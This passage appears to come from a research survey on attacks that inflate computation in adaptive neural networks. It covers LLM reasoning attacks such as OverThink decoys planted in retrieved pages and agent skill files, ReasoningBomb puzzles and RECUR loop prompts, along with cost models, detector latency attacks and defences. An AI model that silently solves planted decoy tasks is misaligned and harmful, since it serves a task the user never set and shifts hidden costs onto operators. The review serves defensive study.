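At each step, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. One of these tokens is a marker that ends the thinking, and its probability acts as an open-ended gate, like Graves's halting unit. If the marker had the same probability $h$ at every step, thinking would last $1/h$ tokens on average. An input that lowered $h$ from 1 in 500 to 1 in 5,000 would make the thinking ten times longer on average. In practice, $h$ depends on the question and on everything the model has written so far, so it changes from step to step.

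Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ReasoningBomb*, approximate the cost of a request as

$$C \approx \kappa\,(L_{\text{in}} + L_{\text{think}} + L_{\text{out}})$$

where the three lengths count the tokens in the prompt, the thinking and the answer, and $\kappa$ is the cost of one token. On difficult tasks, the thinking is by far the largest term. The formula is rough, because a model reads its prompt in parallel but has to write its thinking one token at a time, which makes written tokens more expensive.

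### Switches, levels and budgets

The simplest way for callers to influence this gate is a switch. *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?* (2026) explains that software calling the open Qwen3 models can turn thinking off, which inserts an empty thinking section into the model's turn. The model is trained to answer directly after that section.

OpenAI's GPT models take an effort level, such as low, medium or high, while Claude and Gemini models have accepted a budget of thinking tokens. *Prompt Attack Detection with LLM-as-a-Judge and Mixture-of-Models* (2026) gave Claude and Gemini a budget of 1,024 tokens. Liu and colleagues allowed 32,000, about 31 times as many, for the same kind of model.

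Of these controls, only the budget is set as a number of tokens. A level changes how long the model tends to think, and even switching thinking off doesn't remove all the reasoning. *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking* (2025) reports that on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for strong school students, Qwen3-8B still wrote 4,677 tokens per problem with thinking off, compared with 11,578 with it on. *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models* (2025), a survey, also describes models that often reason at length even when told to skip straight to the answer.

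### Three reasons for long thinking

Some questions need long reasoning because they are hard. Liu and colleagues tested ten models, which used an average of 11,926 tokens on an AIME problem and 1,158 on a short factual question. Someone who sends only AIME problems therefore causes about ten times as much work per request as someone who asks for facts, and may be doing nothing wrong. A gate that blocked this work would also block the hard problems that people buy reasoning models to solve.

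Other inputs only look hard. *When Reasoning Goes Astray* (2026) cites research showing that a question with a missing premise can make a model think longer for no benefit. *Overthink-Triggered Slowdown Attacks on LVLM-Based Robotic Systems* (2026) studies text placed where a robot's camera will see it. Text that seemed to demand careful reasoning reliably slowed the robot's model, but arbitrary text did not. A gate could in principle stop this work early, but the model often has to work on a problem before it can tell that there is no solution.

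A third kind of input interferes with the decision to stop, so that the model repeats itself without making progress. Stopping such a loop does very little harm to legitimate users. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models*, similarly distinguish "overthinking", which stays on the task and still ends normally, from "unbounded drift", in which the model no longer reliably follows the task or reaches an end. Their "overthinking" category doesn't separate questions that are hard from questions that only look hard, the difference that would be hardest for a gate to detect.

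### Decoy problems in retrieved text

*OverThink* (Kumar, Roh and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack on applications that give a reasoning model text from outside sources, such as web pages or code. The attacker plants a decoy in that text, a harmless problem that takes a lot of work to solve. When a user asks an unrelated question, the model solves the decoy before answering. The user sees a normal answer, and whoever pays for the model's tokens pays for the extra reasoning.

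Problems that people find easier can be better decoys than harder ones. Three models used an average of 21,080 thinking tokens on a sudoku but only 8,923 on a 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad problem. Kumar and colleagues suggest that models think longest when a task has many small steps that they can check, because each check can send them back to try again. For most experiments, the researchers chose Markov decision processes, in which the model has to calculate the long-run rewards of moving between a few states.

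They then had a language model write new variants of the decoys, measured how many tokens each used, and fed the most effective back as examples. The planted text also has to give the reasoning model a plausible reason to solve the decoy without mentioning it in its answer. When the reason seemed odd, the model sometimes treated the text as suspicious and ignored the decoy.

The table shows the basic version of the attack, which uses the same planted text for every document, on OpenAI's o1.

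| Questions | Ordinary thinking tokens | Under attack | Added | Factor | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD, short encyclopedia passages | 160 | 7,440 | 7,280 | 46× | 100% → 100% |
| FreshQA, long encyclopedia pages | 570 | 7,150 | 6,580 | 13× | 91% → 95% |
| Stories, where is an object? | 720 | 7,320 | 6,600 | 10× | 34% → 30% |
| Stories, who should do which job? | 1,180 | 7,540 | 6,360 | 6× | 56% → 64% |
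| Stories, who is the murderer? | 1,300 | 7,710 | 6,410 | 6× | 74% → 72% |

The decoy adds roughly 6,400 to 7,300 tokens whatever the user asks. The factor of 46 is high mainly because o1 needed only 160 tokens for the ordinary questions. None of the answers mentioned the decoy, and accuracy rose in some cases and fell in others.

These factors count only thinking tokens. On FreshQA, the model also reads more than 7,000 tokens of web page text, so the attack less than doubles the total number of tokens. At the GPT-5.5 Pro prices quoted by Kumar and colleagues, an output token costs 4.5 times as much as an input token. At that ratio, the attack would raise the bill about 34-fold on SQuAD and fourfold on FreshQA.

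The other eight models had factors of 13 to 39 on SQuAD. But on the murder mysteries, the attack raised the thinking of DeepSeek-R1, an open model, only from 380 tokens to 710. More elaborate decoys, fitted to a particular document, raised GPT-5's thinking on FreshQA to 15,500 tokens, 24 or 28 times the ordinary amount depending on which of the paper's two baselines one uses.

Choosing a lower effort level reduced the damage but didn't prevent it.

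| Effort level of o1 | Ordinary thinking tokens | Under attack | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 350 | 4,940 | 14× |
| Medium | 750 | 7,310 | 10× |
| High | 810 | 10,180 | 13× |

Under attack, o1 at low effort thought six times as long as it ordinarily did at high effort.

### Newer models and coding agents

Kumar and colleagues conclude that newer models are more vulnerable. Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, used 3,900 thinking tokens under attack, compared with 1,710 for Claude 3.7 from early 2025. But a newer model may also think longer about ordinary questions, so these totals don't establish that the attack lengthens its thinking by a larger factor. The evidence is better for OpenAI's models, because o3-mini and GPT-5 both ordinarily used 560 tokens on FreshQA, and the attack raised this to 2,180 for o3-mini and 3,610 for GPT-5.

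The researchers also planted decoys in files read by coding agents, which let a model write and run programs. The decoys worked best in a skill file, which tells the agent how to do a certain kind of task. In OpenCode running Kimi K2.6, thinking rose from 722 tokens to 9,175, a factor of 12.7. The paper's abstract gives a factor of 17, but that figure isn't in the detailed results. The factor was 4.3 in Codex with GPT-5.4 and 2.8 in Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5. All the finished programs still passed their tests.

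Counting only thinking tokens understates the effect on Claude Code, whose output rose from 2,495 tokens to 10,545, a factor of 4.2. Kumar and colleagues found that agents sometimes wrote extra programs to solve the decoy, which puts the wasted work in the output instead of the thinking.

*CODE* (2026) also plants text in the documents that a model retrieves, but uses contradictions to prolong the reasoning. In both cases, the person who asks the question has no part in the attack. With OverThink, the gate works correctly in a narrow sense, because the decoy does take thousands of tokens to solve, but the model makes the mistake of accepting a task that the user never set.

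### Puzzles written to order

The attacker in *ReasoningBomb* is a user, perhaps with a flat-rate subscription, who wants each request to use as much computation as possible. Liu and colleagues trained a small language model to write short puzzles that make other models think for a long time.

An attacker normally scores a puzzle by waiting for the victim model to finish, so better puzzles take longer to score. In one test, the wait grew from 23 seconds to 191. Liu and colleagues avoided this wait by training a small predictor on the internal state of one open model. The predictor estimates how long the model will think before it starts thinking, and takes about 0.2 milliseconds. Its estimates had a correlation of 0.75 with the actual lengths on the model it was trained on, and 0.56 on a different one. A model's internal state when it first reads a question can therefore predict fairly well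 how long it will think, and an attacker can use that prediction to optimise puzzles.

The table gives averages over ten models, two of which don't produce separate thinking. The tokens written include both thinking and answer.

| Input | Prompt tokens | Tokens written | Written per prompt token |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 problems | about 123 | 11,926 | 97 |
| Puzzles from a model without special training | 270 | 13,904 | 51 |
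| ReasoningBomb, limit of 128 prompt tokens | 60 | 17,096 | 287 |
| ReasoningBomb, limit of 256 | 181 | 18,759 | 104 |
| ReasoningBomb, limit of 512 | 375 | 17,570 | 47 |

The paper's abstract gives an "amplification ratio" of 286.7, which is output length divided by input length for the shortest puzzles, as shown in the last column. This doesn't measure amplification, because it doesn't compare the attack with ordinary inputs. An ordinary AIME problem already has a ratio of 97. Halving the length of a prompt doubles the ratio even if the output stays the same length. The ratio also misleads a provider about which attacks are worse, since the puzzles with a ratio of 104 make models write more than those with a ratio of 287. The ratio would matter if the attacker paid for each token sent, but a subscriber usually pays the same whatever the prompt's length.

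The same paper reports that its puzzles use 6 to 7 times as many tokens as ordinary queries, which is closer to a true amplification factor. The figure for ordinary queries is an average of short factual questions, at 1,158 tokens, and trick questions, at 4,267. The most effective puzzles use 16 times as many tokens as the factual questions, 4.4 times as many as the trick questions, and only 1.6 times as many as AIME problems.

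Much of the effect comes from simply asking for a difficult puzzle. A small model given the same instructions but no special training wrote puzzles that were already more demanding than AIME problems, and the training added another 35%. The effect varied widely between victim models. DeepSeek-R1 used about 1.2 times as many tokens on the attack puzzles as on AIME problems, while GPT-5 used 4.4 times as many, because it solved the AIME problems in only 2,222 tokens.

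It is unclear how many of the puzzles are hard and how many only look hard. The training examples included nested logic puzzles and contradictory constraints, so both kinds probably occur. Both are difficult to distinguish from legitimate questions. Liu and colleagues combined a filter for unnatural text with a language model used to detect attempts to provoke excessive reasoning, and together these flagged only 0.2% of the longest puzzles.

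### Thinking in circles

In *RECUR*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) target the model's decision to stop reasoning. They turn simple school mathematics problems into false claims, for example by stating that a wrong answer is correct. The model works out the right answer, compares it with the claim, treats its own answer as possibly wrong and starts again.

This alone rarely produces an endless loop, so the researchers steer the model towards one. For each of the five most likely next tokens $x$, they calculate

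$$\frac{p(x)}{H(\text{next}\mid x)}$$

The numerator is the probability of $x$. The denominator is the entropy of the model's prediction for the token after $x$, which is low when the model is nearly certain what comes next. The researchers always choose the token with the highest ratio, which leads the model into text that it can predict with increasing certainty, until it repeats itself. The ratio tends to fall over time in normal thinking, but it rises as the model approaches a loop.

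Steering requires control over the tokens the model writes, which users of a public service don't have. But Wang and colleagues noticed that a model given its own earlier thinking as a prompt tends to repeat that thinking. So they cut the looping text down to about a thousand tokens and used it as an ordinary prompt.

The search produced a loop in 20 of 60 attempts on three open models. The resulting prompts made these models think 4.3 to 11.7 times as long as the original school problems did. The false claims without steering made them think 2.6 to 3.0 times as long, so on two of the models most of the increase came from the steering.

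Those results use a temperature of zero, where the model always picks the most likely next token. At a temperature of 1, where it samples tokens according to their probabilities, the factors fell to between 2.6 and 3.5. Randomness gives the model a chance to leave the loop, and many services use some randomness by default.

The same prompts made thinking 5.9 to 10.1 times as long on models that the researchers reached only through an online service, including o1 and Grok 4. This is good evidence that the prompts transfer, but not that the loops do, because Wang and colleagues report a loop in only one of these models, Gemini 2.5 Flash. One run on that model reached 64,440 tokens. If the reported average of 4,461 tokens over 20 prompts includes that run, the other 19 averaged about 1,300, less than twice the ordinary length.

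The three papers don't reliably show which attack is strongest, because they test each other's methods outside their original settings. Kumar and colleagues found that ReasoningBomb barely lengthened o1's thinking in their test of retrieved documents. Wang and colleagues replaced OverThink's long documents with short mathematics problems and found that the attack had almost no effect on their three open models.

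### Factors that measure the limit

Suppose a share $s$ of attacked runs reaches the token limit $M$, the other runs average $m$ tokens, and ordinary runs average $n$. The reported factor is then

$$\frac{(1-s)\,m + s\,M}{n}$$

When $s$ is close to 1, as it probably was for the sponge examples on translation models, the factor is about $M/n$. If a loop would never end, its factor depends on the limit that stops it.

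The table compares the *RECUR* results on open models with one result from *ReasoningBomb*. In these tests, *RECUR* limited the prompt and output together to about 16,000 tokens, while *ReasoningBomb* limited the output to 32,768 tokens. The last column uses the longest attacked run for *RECUR* and the output limit for *ReasoningBomb*.

| Model and attack | Ordinary tokens | Attacked, average | Factor | Factor if every run reached the limit |
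|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, RECUR | 616 | 5,884 | 9.6× | 25× |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, RECUR | 521 | 6,089 | 11.7× | 28× |
| QwQ-32B, RECUR | 1,796 | 7,745 | 4.3× | 8.7× |
| Nemotron 3 Nano, ReasoningBomb | 4,464 | 32,530 | 7.3× | 7.3× |

Nemotron used 99% of its output limit. With the same puzzles and model, halving that limit would have reduced the factor to about 3.7, and doubling it might have raised the factor to almost 15. Under attack, QwQ wrote more than the two smaller models, but its factor is lower because it also writes more on ordinary questions. OverThink's figures depend less on limits because o1 finishes the decoy after about 7,000 tokens and then answers.

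### The choice to think at all

Some models choose whether to think before answering. *Construting Reverse Thinking* (2026) describes three training methods, AutoThink, Large Hybrid-Reasoning Models and AdaptThink, that reward a model for skipping the thinking when a question doesn't need it. The model learns an effort gate at the start of the response. *The Zero-Step Thinking* (2025) treats this choice as a harder version of early exit, because the model must make it before writing any reasoning.

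Tests of the attacks above measured how long a model thinks, not how often an input makes it start, so they don't show how easily an attacker could make this gate turn thinking on. The output lengths with thinking on and off indicate how much an attacker could gain by doing so. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, Qwen3-8B wrote 1,245 tokens with thinking off and 7,481 with it on, six times as many. For Qwen3-4B on mathematics problems, *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking* implies a ratio of 4.9, while *Path-Lock Expert* (2026) implies 6.4.

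The headroom follows the same formula as for a router. If thinking makes the output six times as long, an attacker who always triggers it could multiply the average length by 4 if the model normally thinks on a tenth of its inputs, and by 1.7 if it normally thinks on half. Once thinking has started, the open-ended gate controls how long it lasts, so the attacker can also try to prolong it.

An attacker would probably cause the most waste by turning thinking on for simple questions, where the extra work brings the user little or no benefit. *Post-Reasoning* (2026) cites a benchmark with 72 subject areas in which thinking brings little or no benefit, and notes that it can make some answers worse.

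Kumar and colleagues warn that retrieved text could also push a system that sets its effort level automatically towards a higher level, much as Shafran and colleagues' prefixes pushed queries towards a stronger model. They suggest choosing the level from the user's question alone. That would keep a planted document from raising the level, but it wouldn't help against a user who words the question to look difficult.

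## When does extra computation become a real failure?

When a reasoning model thinks ten times as long, the harm to its owner may be large or almost nothing, depending on who pays for the tokens and who is waiting for the answer. For every kind of gate, the harm depends on the system around the model, so it can't be judged from the model's amplification factor alone.

### From one stage to the whole system

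Suppose a system takes time $T$ to process an ordinary input, and one stage accounts for a share $f$ of that time. An attack that multiplies the stage's time by $A$ raises it from $fT$ to $AfT$ and leaves the remaining $(1-f)T$ unchanged. The whole system therefore slows down by a factor of

$$\frac{(1-f)T + AfT}{T} = 1 + f(A-1)$$

Gu and colleagues use this formula to work out when a system misses a deadline $D$. It does so only if

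$$A > 1 + \frac{D/T - 1}{f}$$

A robot that needs 40 milliseconds per camera image and spends 10 of them in an early-exit classifier has $f = 0.25$. An attack that quadruples the classifier's time raises the total to 70 milliseconds, a factor of 1.75. If the robot has to respond within 100 milliseconds, only an attack with $A$ above 7 makes it late, and no such input exists if the classifier's headroom in running time is 5. If the deadline is 60 milliseconds, any attack with $A$ above 3 makes the robot late.

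An attack can slow one stage of a system far more than it slows the whole system. SlowTrack, an attack on the camera systems of self-driving cars, floods the tracker, the software that follows each object from one image to the next, with false objects. Gu and colleagues report that it slowed the tracking stage by an average factor of 453.8 and the whole camera pipeline by 28.4. The formula implies that tracking normally took only about 6% of the pipeline's time. Another attack, Groundswell, gave an object detector 188 times as many candidate boxes to sort through, but the detector's total time rose only from 15.2 to 41.4 milliseconds.

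Attacks on gates lose less of their effect in this way, because the gated network often accounts for most of the system's work, making $f$ close to 1. But a gate that can only skip computation limits $A$ from the start. The formula also assumes that stages run one after another and that the attack slows only one of them. The second assumption failed in the traffic pipeline, where every false car triggered a call to a plate reader and so added work to later stages.

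### Building for the average

The next calculation concerns a service with many users. Let the full network without gates cost 1 unit per input, an ordinary input with gates 0.4, and an attacked input 1.05, where the extra 0.05 is the work of the gates. If a share $h$ of the traffic is hostile, the average cost is

$$0.4\,(1-h) + 1.05\,h = 0.4 + 0.65\,h$$

This reaches 1 when $h$ is about 92%. Below that, the gates still save computation on average. But an owner who looks only at that average might underestimate the attack, because the amount of hardware usually depends on the expected load.

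| Capacity per input | Spare capacity, relative to the ordinary load | Hostile share that uses it up |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 25% | 15% |
| 0.6 | 50% | 31% |
| 0.8 | 100% | 62% |
| 1.0 | 150% | 92% |
| 1.05 | 163% | 100% |

An operator who builds for an average of 0.5 has a reasonable margin for busy days, but loses it when 15% of the traffic is hostile. Long queues form before the hostile share reaches that level, as in the GateDrain simulation. An operator who buys enough capacity for 1.05 is safe from this attack, but then the gates save energy but no hardware.

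An attacker can also overload the service with ordinary requests. For every 100 requests the operator expects, a capacity of 0.5 leaves 10 units to spare, which 25 additional ordinary requests or about 10 crafted ones would use up. Crafting the inputs therefore makes a flood 2.6 times as effective, a factor equal to the headroom, 1.05/0.4. This is a real advantage, but the attacker still needs many crafted images to bring down a server.

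### Savings that the hardware never delivered

An attack can add at most the time that skipping actually saved, plus the time the gates take to run. On graphics processors, skipping often saves much less time than the operation count suggests, because these chips get their speed from processing many inputs together.

In *LEAP*, Kapadia, Mishra and colleagues (2026) trained a 12-layer network that turns sentences into lists of numbers for search engines. The network stops when two successive layers give nearly the same result. It used 6.7 layers on average for ordinary sentences, which should make it 1.80 times as fast. The measured speedup depended on the batch.

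| Sentences per batch | All layers | With early exit | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.46 ms | 5.25 ms | 1.61× |
| 8 | 11.51 ms | 8.75 ms | 1.32× |
| 32 | 13.14 ms | 10.61 ms | 1.24× |

With 32 sentences per batch, undoing the entire saving would add only 24% to the running time. But checking for exits takes additional time, which can be substantial. With a very strict threshold and one sentence at a time, the network used 11.1 layers on average and ran at 0.69 times the speed of the same network without exits. Inputs crafted never to exit would probably cause a similar slowdown at the normal threshold. If so, they would take about 2.3 times as long as ordinary sentences, more than the layer count implies. The 2.3 figure is rough because Kapadia and colleagues put the overhead of checking at about 22%, which doesn't fully explain the 0.69.

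*Batched Early-Exit LLM Inference Done Right with DREX* (Liu, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) considers a language model in which 90% of tokens exit after a quarter of the layers. A single request then runs 3.1 times as fast. In a batch, the processor has to load a layer if even one token needs it, as with FlexiDepth, and the usual way of skipping layers gained at most 7.0% on a model with 70 billion weights.

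A hostile request therefore does the most harm in a small batch. If tokens exit independently, all four tokens in a batch of four exit together in 66% of steps, and the average step takes about half the full time. If one of the four requests never exits, every step takes the full time, and the other three users wait about twice as long. In a batch of 64, all tokens exit together in only about 0.1% of steps, so an attacker has almost no speed-up to remove. DREX recovers some of the speed-up lost to inefficient batching by making the continuing tokens wait and processing them together. This raised the speed-up to about 2.2, but it also gives an attacker more to remove.

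Small devices usually process one image at a time and can save more. In *EdgeServing* (2026), the last exit of ResNet-152 took roughly 6 to 8 times as long as the first. *A Comparative Study of CNN Optimization Methods for Edge AI* (2026) found that early exits made ResNet-152 up to 2.24 times as fast. But the already compact MobileNet-V2 ran at 0.85 to 0.95 times its original speed in settings chosen for accuracy, because few images exited early and all images had to pass through the extra classifiers.

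Those classifiers also change the capacity calculation. According to *UniExit* (2026), running them in a conventional early-exit design raised the number of operations to 133.9% of the original for ResNet-50 and 145.7% for a MobileNet. If an attacked input takes 1.34 units of computation instead of 1.05, the service built for 0.5 reaches its limit when 11% of the traffic is hostile, and early exits no longer save any computation at 64%.

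### Batteries, deadlines, shared servers and bills

On a battery-powered device, the end-to-end formula works with energy in place of time. If the network uses 30% of the device's power and a continuous attack doubles the network's consumption, the battery lasts 77% as long. If the attacker is present only a tenth of the time, the battery lasts 97% as long, so draining it noticeably faster requires something like a permanent patch in front of the camera.

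Gu and colleagues warn that a small ratio can hide a large absolute increase. The fixed pattern that Raptis and Stratigopoulos applied to three spiking networks raised synaptic operations by a factor of only 1.09 on hand gestures, but it added an estimated 808 microjoules per input, the most of the three. At one input per second, that adds up to 25.5 kilojoules a year. The share of battery life lost depends on the ratio, though, and a factor of 1.09 shortens battery life by at most 8%.

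Vehicles and robots have deadlines, so even a short attack can cause a failure. Whether an attack has any consequence may depend on the size of the perturbation. TrackFlood, another attack on trackers, slowed one pipeline by a factor of 1.09 to 1.47 when it could change pixel values by up to 8/255, and the pipeline still met every 33-millisecond deadline. With changes of up to 32/255 and a different tracker, the slowdown reached a factor of 13.54 and the pipeline missed every deadline.

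False objects can also stay in a tracker's memory after the image that caused them is gone. When the SlowTrack attack was tested on a small computer for vehicles, the average number of tracked objects rose from 20.5 to 1,677.7, and the tracking time rose from 3.27 to 139.90 milliseconds. This 43-fold slowdown, compared with 453.8-fold in another set-up, shows how much the result depends on the set-up. In a driving simulator, SlowTrack caused a crash in about 95% of runs, compared with about 30% for earlier attacks. A car that stops safely when its perception is late would block the road instead of crashing. Gu and colleagues list one attack on a real vehicle testbed, which worked through messages between vehicles, but they list no full road test.

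These attacks increase the number of objects that a later stage must handle. Gates inside a network that can only skip computation are easier to plan for, since an engineer can open all of them on the actual device, time the run and compare it with the deadline.

Users of a shared server compete for processor time and for the memory that holds each unfinished text. Gu and colleagues describe an attack called Fill and Squeeze and report that long outputs mattered less than direct pressure on this memory and on the scheduler. The number of extra tokens may therefore be a poor guide to how long other users wait.

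Extra computation costs money from the first extra token, even if the server is idle and the answer arrives in time. The OverThink decoys added about 7,000 thinking tokens to a request. At an assumed price of 10 dollars per million tokens, that's 7 cents, so an attacker would need about 1.4 million requests to cause a loss of 100,000 dollars. A busy application could process that many, but on a small one, the attack would hit the spending limit or be noticed first.

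### What the attacker pays

Gu and colleagues recommend expressing the attacker's and the victim's costs in money, including failed attempts in the attacker's cost and only the additional expense in the victim's. Few papers provide these figures, but some of the figures can be estimated.

A backward pass takes roughly twice as much computation as a forward pass, so DeepSloth's 30 steps require about as much computation as 90 forward passes for each image. On the VGG-16 network for CIFAR-10, the finished image adds about three quarters of a forward pass to the victim's computation. The attacker would have to send it about 120 times before the victim's extra computation matched the attacker's own, and a server that stores recent answers would do the extra work only once.

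Crafting inputs for a skip-only gate makes sense mainly when the attacker can't send more images, because sending more ordinary ones requires no preparation. The service may limit the number of requests or charge for each one, or the input may come from a camera that takes a fixed number of pictures per second. Perturbations that work on any input, such as the universal prefixes for routers, can be prepared once and reused many times, and the repeated-token prompts that overload one expert need no preparation.

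Attacks on open-ended gates are more cost-effective for the attacker. An attacker prepares an OverThink decoy once, and the operator then pays for the extra computation every time someone's question retrieves the page that contains the decoy.

The attacker may also need access to the model. Most of the strongest results on image networks come from white-box attacks, which need the model's weights. A cloud provider can keep the weights secret, but when a phone or camera runs the network itself, the attacker has physical access to the device. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (Tsiatsikas, Fakis and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 71 papers on such devices. About a quarter of the attack papers concern stealing intellectual property, including the models, and roughly a third concern adversarial inputs. The review found no papers on defences against adversarial inputs. White-box attacks are therefore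 more plausible on these devices, which have small batteries, than on cloud services.

None of this protects a target if someone would gain a lot from its failure. Gu and colleagues point out that an attacker who wants to delay one particular vehicle may be willing to use a lot of computation for a small effect.

### Re-testing the attacks on object detectors

Many latency attacks target object detectors, which propose thousands of boxes and then remove duplicates in a step called non-maximum suppression (NMS). This step takes longer when more boxes enter it. *Overload* (2023) filled images with false boxes and reported that two detectors took 13.0 and 11.0 times as long on a Jetson NX, a small computer for robots.

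In *Latency NMS Attacks*, Monteuuis and colleagues tested four such attacks, including Overload, with a framework called EVADE. According to Gu and colleagues, the tests covered 15 versions of the YOLO detector, seven hardware platforms and three datasets. The attacks did not work on other versions or sizes of the detector. Perturbations meant for any image failed when the dataset changed, even from one set of driving scenes to another. Monteuuis and colleagues could not reproduce the claimed slowdowns and found that later stages could tolerate the delays. They conclude that these attacks "are just fantasy" in their current form.

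Part of the disagreement is about what counts as harm. Overload's 13-fold slowdown would raise processing time from 16.4 milliseconds to about 213, which still meets some of the limits of 100 to 500 milliseconds that EVADE used for most applications. Harm also depends on the configuration. When NMS runs on an ordinary processor, YOLOv5 passes it up to 25,000 boxes and an attack could cause a delay of 2 seconds, but YOLOv8 passes it at most 8,000 and stays below 500 milliseconds.

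Gu and colleagues also find weaknesses in the re-test. It timed NMS on artificial sets of boxes and calculated whether an attack could reach the limits, rather than running every attack on every platform. It also covers only one family of detectors. *Can't Slow Me Down* (2025) reports less reassuring results on small hardware, where a detector on a Jetson Orin NX processed only 13 images per second under attack, compared with 43 after the researchers added their defence.

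The finding that attacks transfer poorly between models probably applies to many gates. QuantAttack's perturbations did not slow a second model, and DeepSloth's usually removed only a small part of another network's savings. Text and router attacks sometimes transferred much better, so poor transfer isn't a general rule. Configuration matters for other gates too, since the exit threshold, batch size and software all change how much time an attack can add.

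The argument that post-processing takes little time is less relevant to gates. NMS is normally a small part of a detector's work and runs quickly on a graphics processor, whereas a gate often controls most of the network. An attack on an early exit can therefore have a noticeable effect without creating thousands of false objects. But no one appears to have repeated the published attacks on gates across many models and devices, as EVADE did for detectors. Gu and colleagues know only of isolated attempts to reproduce latency attacks outside the NMS family, including the failed attempt on sponge examples.

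### Stolen keys and official lists

The large losses that companies reported in 2026 came instead from stolen keys or login tokens. *LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m* (Muncaster, 2026) describes incidents that Google's security firm Mandiant investigated at banks, retailers, technology companies and transport companies. Criminals used the stolen credentials to run language models at the victims' expense, often to resell the access. Charges exceeded 100,000 dollars in a single day at some organisations and reached a million dollars in total at others.

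A thief with a key can send unlimited requests of any kind, so they don't need to fool a gate. These incidents show that computation is worth stealing and that a bill can grow for hours before anyone stops it, but they aren't evidence that crafted inputs cause such losses. Crafted inputs may also be harder to recognise afterwards, since they can look like difficult questions.

Official classifications mostly put the two threats together. In August 2026, OWASP, a non-profit organisation for software security, published a new list of the ten main risks for applications built on language models. *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026*, a summary by the security company Invicti, explains that "unbounded consumption" rose from tenth place to sixth. The entry used to focus on denial of service and now emphasises that an attacker can spend little to cause large costs. It covers crafted prompts, stolen credentials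 and manipulated workflows, so its higher rank doesn't show how common crafted inputs are.

The US standards institute NIST classifies attacks on machine learning by whether they violate integrity, availability or confidentiality. Gu and colleagues place latency attacks under availability, which they describe as one small category in that scheme. MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, maintains a general list of software weaknesses, where the closest match is "uncontrolled resource consumption". GCVE's *CWE-400 Uncontrolled Resource Consumption* links 6,067 known vulnerabilities in all kinds of software to this weakness. OWASP GenAI Security Project's *OWASP GenAI LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) maps its risks to MITRE's weakness list, to NIST's work and to ATLAS, MITRE's catalogue of attacks on AI systems. OWASP's list covers only language models, so it excludes image classifiers with early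 exits, but the broader NIST and MITRE categories still apply to them.

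## Can the gate itself be made harder to fool?

A network's owner can try to make its gate treat an altered input as it would have treated the original. Most published defences do this by retraining the network or cleaning the input, and both usually lose some accuracy or add computation on ordinary inputs. Since an attack on a skip-only gate can do little more than undo the computational savings, a defence can easily do more harm than the attack.

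Suppose a defence adds $c$ units of work to each ordinary input and removes $r$ units from each attacked one. It lowers the average work only if the hostile share of the traffic is above

$$h^* = \frac{c}{c+r}$$

A defence that adds 1 unit of computation to each clean input and removes 9 from each hostile one therefore reduces total computation once more than 10% of inputs are hostile. An owner with a strict deadline might accept a higher break-even share $h^*$, because a single slow input can cause a missed deadline.

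### Training on attacked inputs

Adversarial training shows the network altered inputs during training and teaches it to answer them correctly. An attack looks for the worst perturbation within the budget, training adjusts the weights $w$ to reduce the error on the altered input, and the two steps repeat:

$$\min_w \sum_{(x,y)} \;\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} \mathcal{L}\bigl(f_w(x+\delta),\,y\bigr)$$

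If an exit learns to assign high confidence to the correct class on altered images, those images will also exit early. What the exit learns depends on the attack used to generate the training images.

Hong and colleagues tried this against DeepSloth on a VGG-16 network for CIFAR-10. They first trained the network, without exits, on a standard attack meant to cause wrong answers. They then added exits and trained those on various attacks. The last column gives $h^*$, calculated from the efficacy figures.

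| Exits trained on | Efficacy, ordinary images | Efficacy, DeepSloth | Accuracy, ordinary images | Accuracy, wrong-answer attack on all exits | $h^*$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 0.77 | 0.01 | 89% | 10% | – |
| Wrong-answer attack on the final output | 0.61 | 0.33 | 72% | 23% | 33% |
| Wrong-answer attack on all exits | 0.53 | 0.32 | 72% | 35% | 44% |
| DeepSloth | 0.74 | 0.44 | 72% | 14% | 7% |
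| DeepSloth and the final-output attack | 0.61 | 0.33 | 73% | 23% | 33% |

Training the exits on DeepSloth kept nearly all the usual savings in computation, and attacked images used a little over half of the network instead of all of it. But accuracy fell by 17 percentage points. All the defended versions lost about the same amount of accuracy, probably because they share a base network trained on attacks meant to cause wrong answers. The experiment didn't include a version with an ordinary base network, so we don't know how much accuracy would fall from protecting only the exits.

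Training on the two kinds of attack also seems to push the network's confidence in opposite directions. Wrong-answer attacks make exits confident about the wrong class, so a network trained on them probably learns to be less confident, and fewer ordinary images exit early. DeepSloth lowers confidence at the exits, so training on it restores that confidence, but the network then gives more wrong answers under wrong-answer attacks. Training on both worked no better against DeepSloth than training on wrong-answer attacks alone.

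*Triple Wins*, a 2020 paper by Hu and colleagues, combined early exits with adversarial training to make networks accurate, robust and efficient at once. The attack on all exits comes from that paper, and Hong and colleagues describe their own training as similar to it. *Triple Wins* came out before DeepSloth, which Hong and colleagues believe was the first study of slowdowns in multi-exit networks. The nearest test of the *Triple Wins* approach is therefore the table's third row, where DeepSloth still removed about 40% of the remaining efficacy.

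Similarly, *BERT Loses Patience* tested PABEE, the patience rule for language models, only against attacks on accuracy. WAFFLE later cut PABEE's efficacy on film reviews from 0.37 to 0.08.

Coalson and colleagues then tried adversarial training on PABEE and got much worse results than Hong and colleagues had. They altered a fifth of the texts in each training batch, using either A2T, a fast word-substitution attack, or a version of WAFFLE built on it. At the usual patience setting of 6, efficacy was 0.04 on both ordinary and attacked texts. The trained network already ran every layer on every text, so WAFFLE could not slow it down.

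Lowering the patience to 2 recovered little of the lost savings. In most cases the network skipped 1 to 9% of its layers on ordinary texts, compared with 20 to 33% before the training. One version kept an efficacy of 0.65 with and without the attack, but its accuracy was 53% on a task with two possible answers, so it had learned almost nothing.

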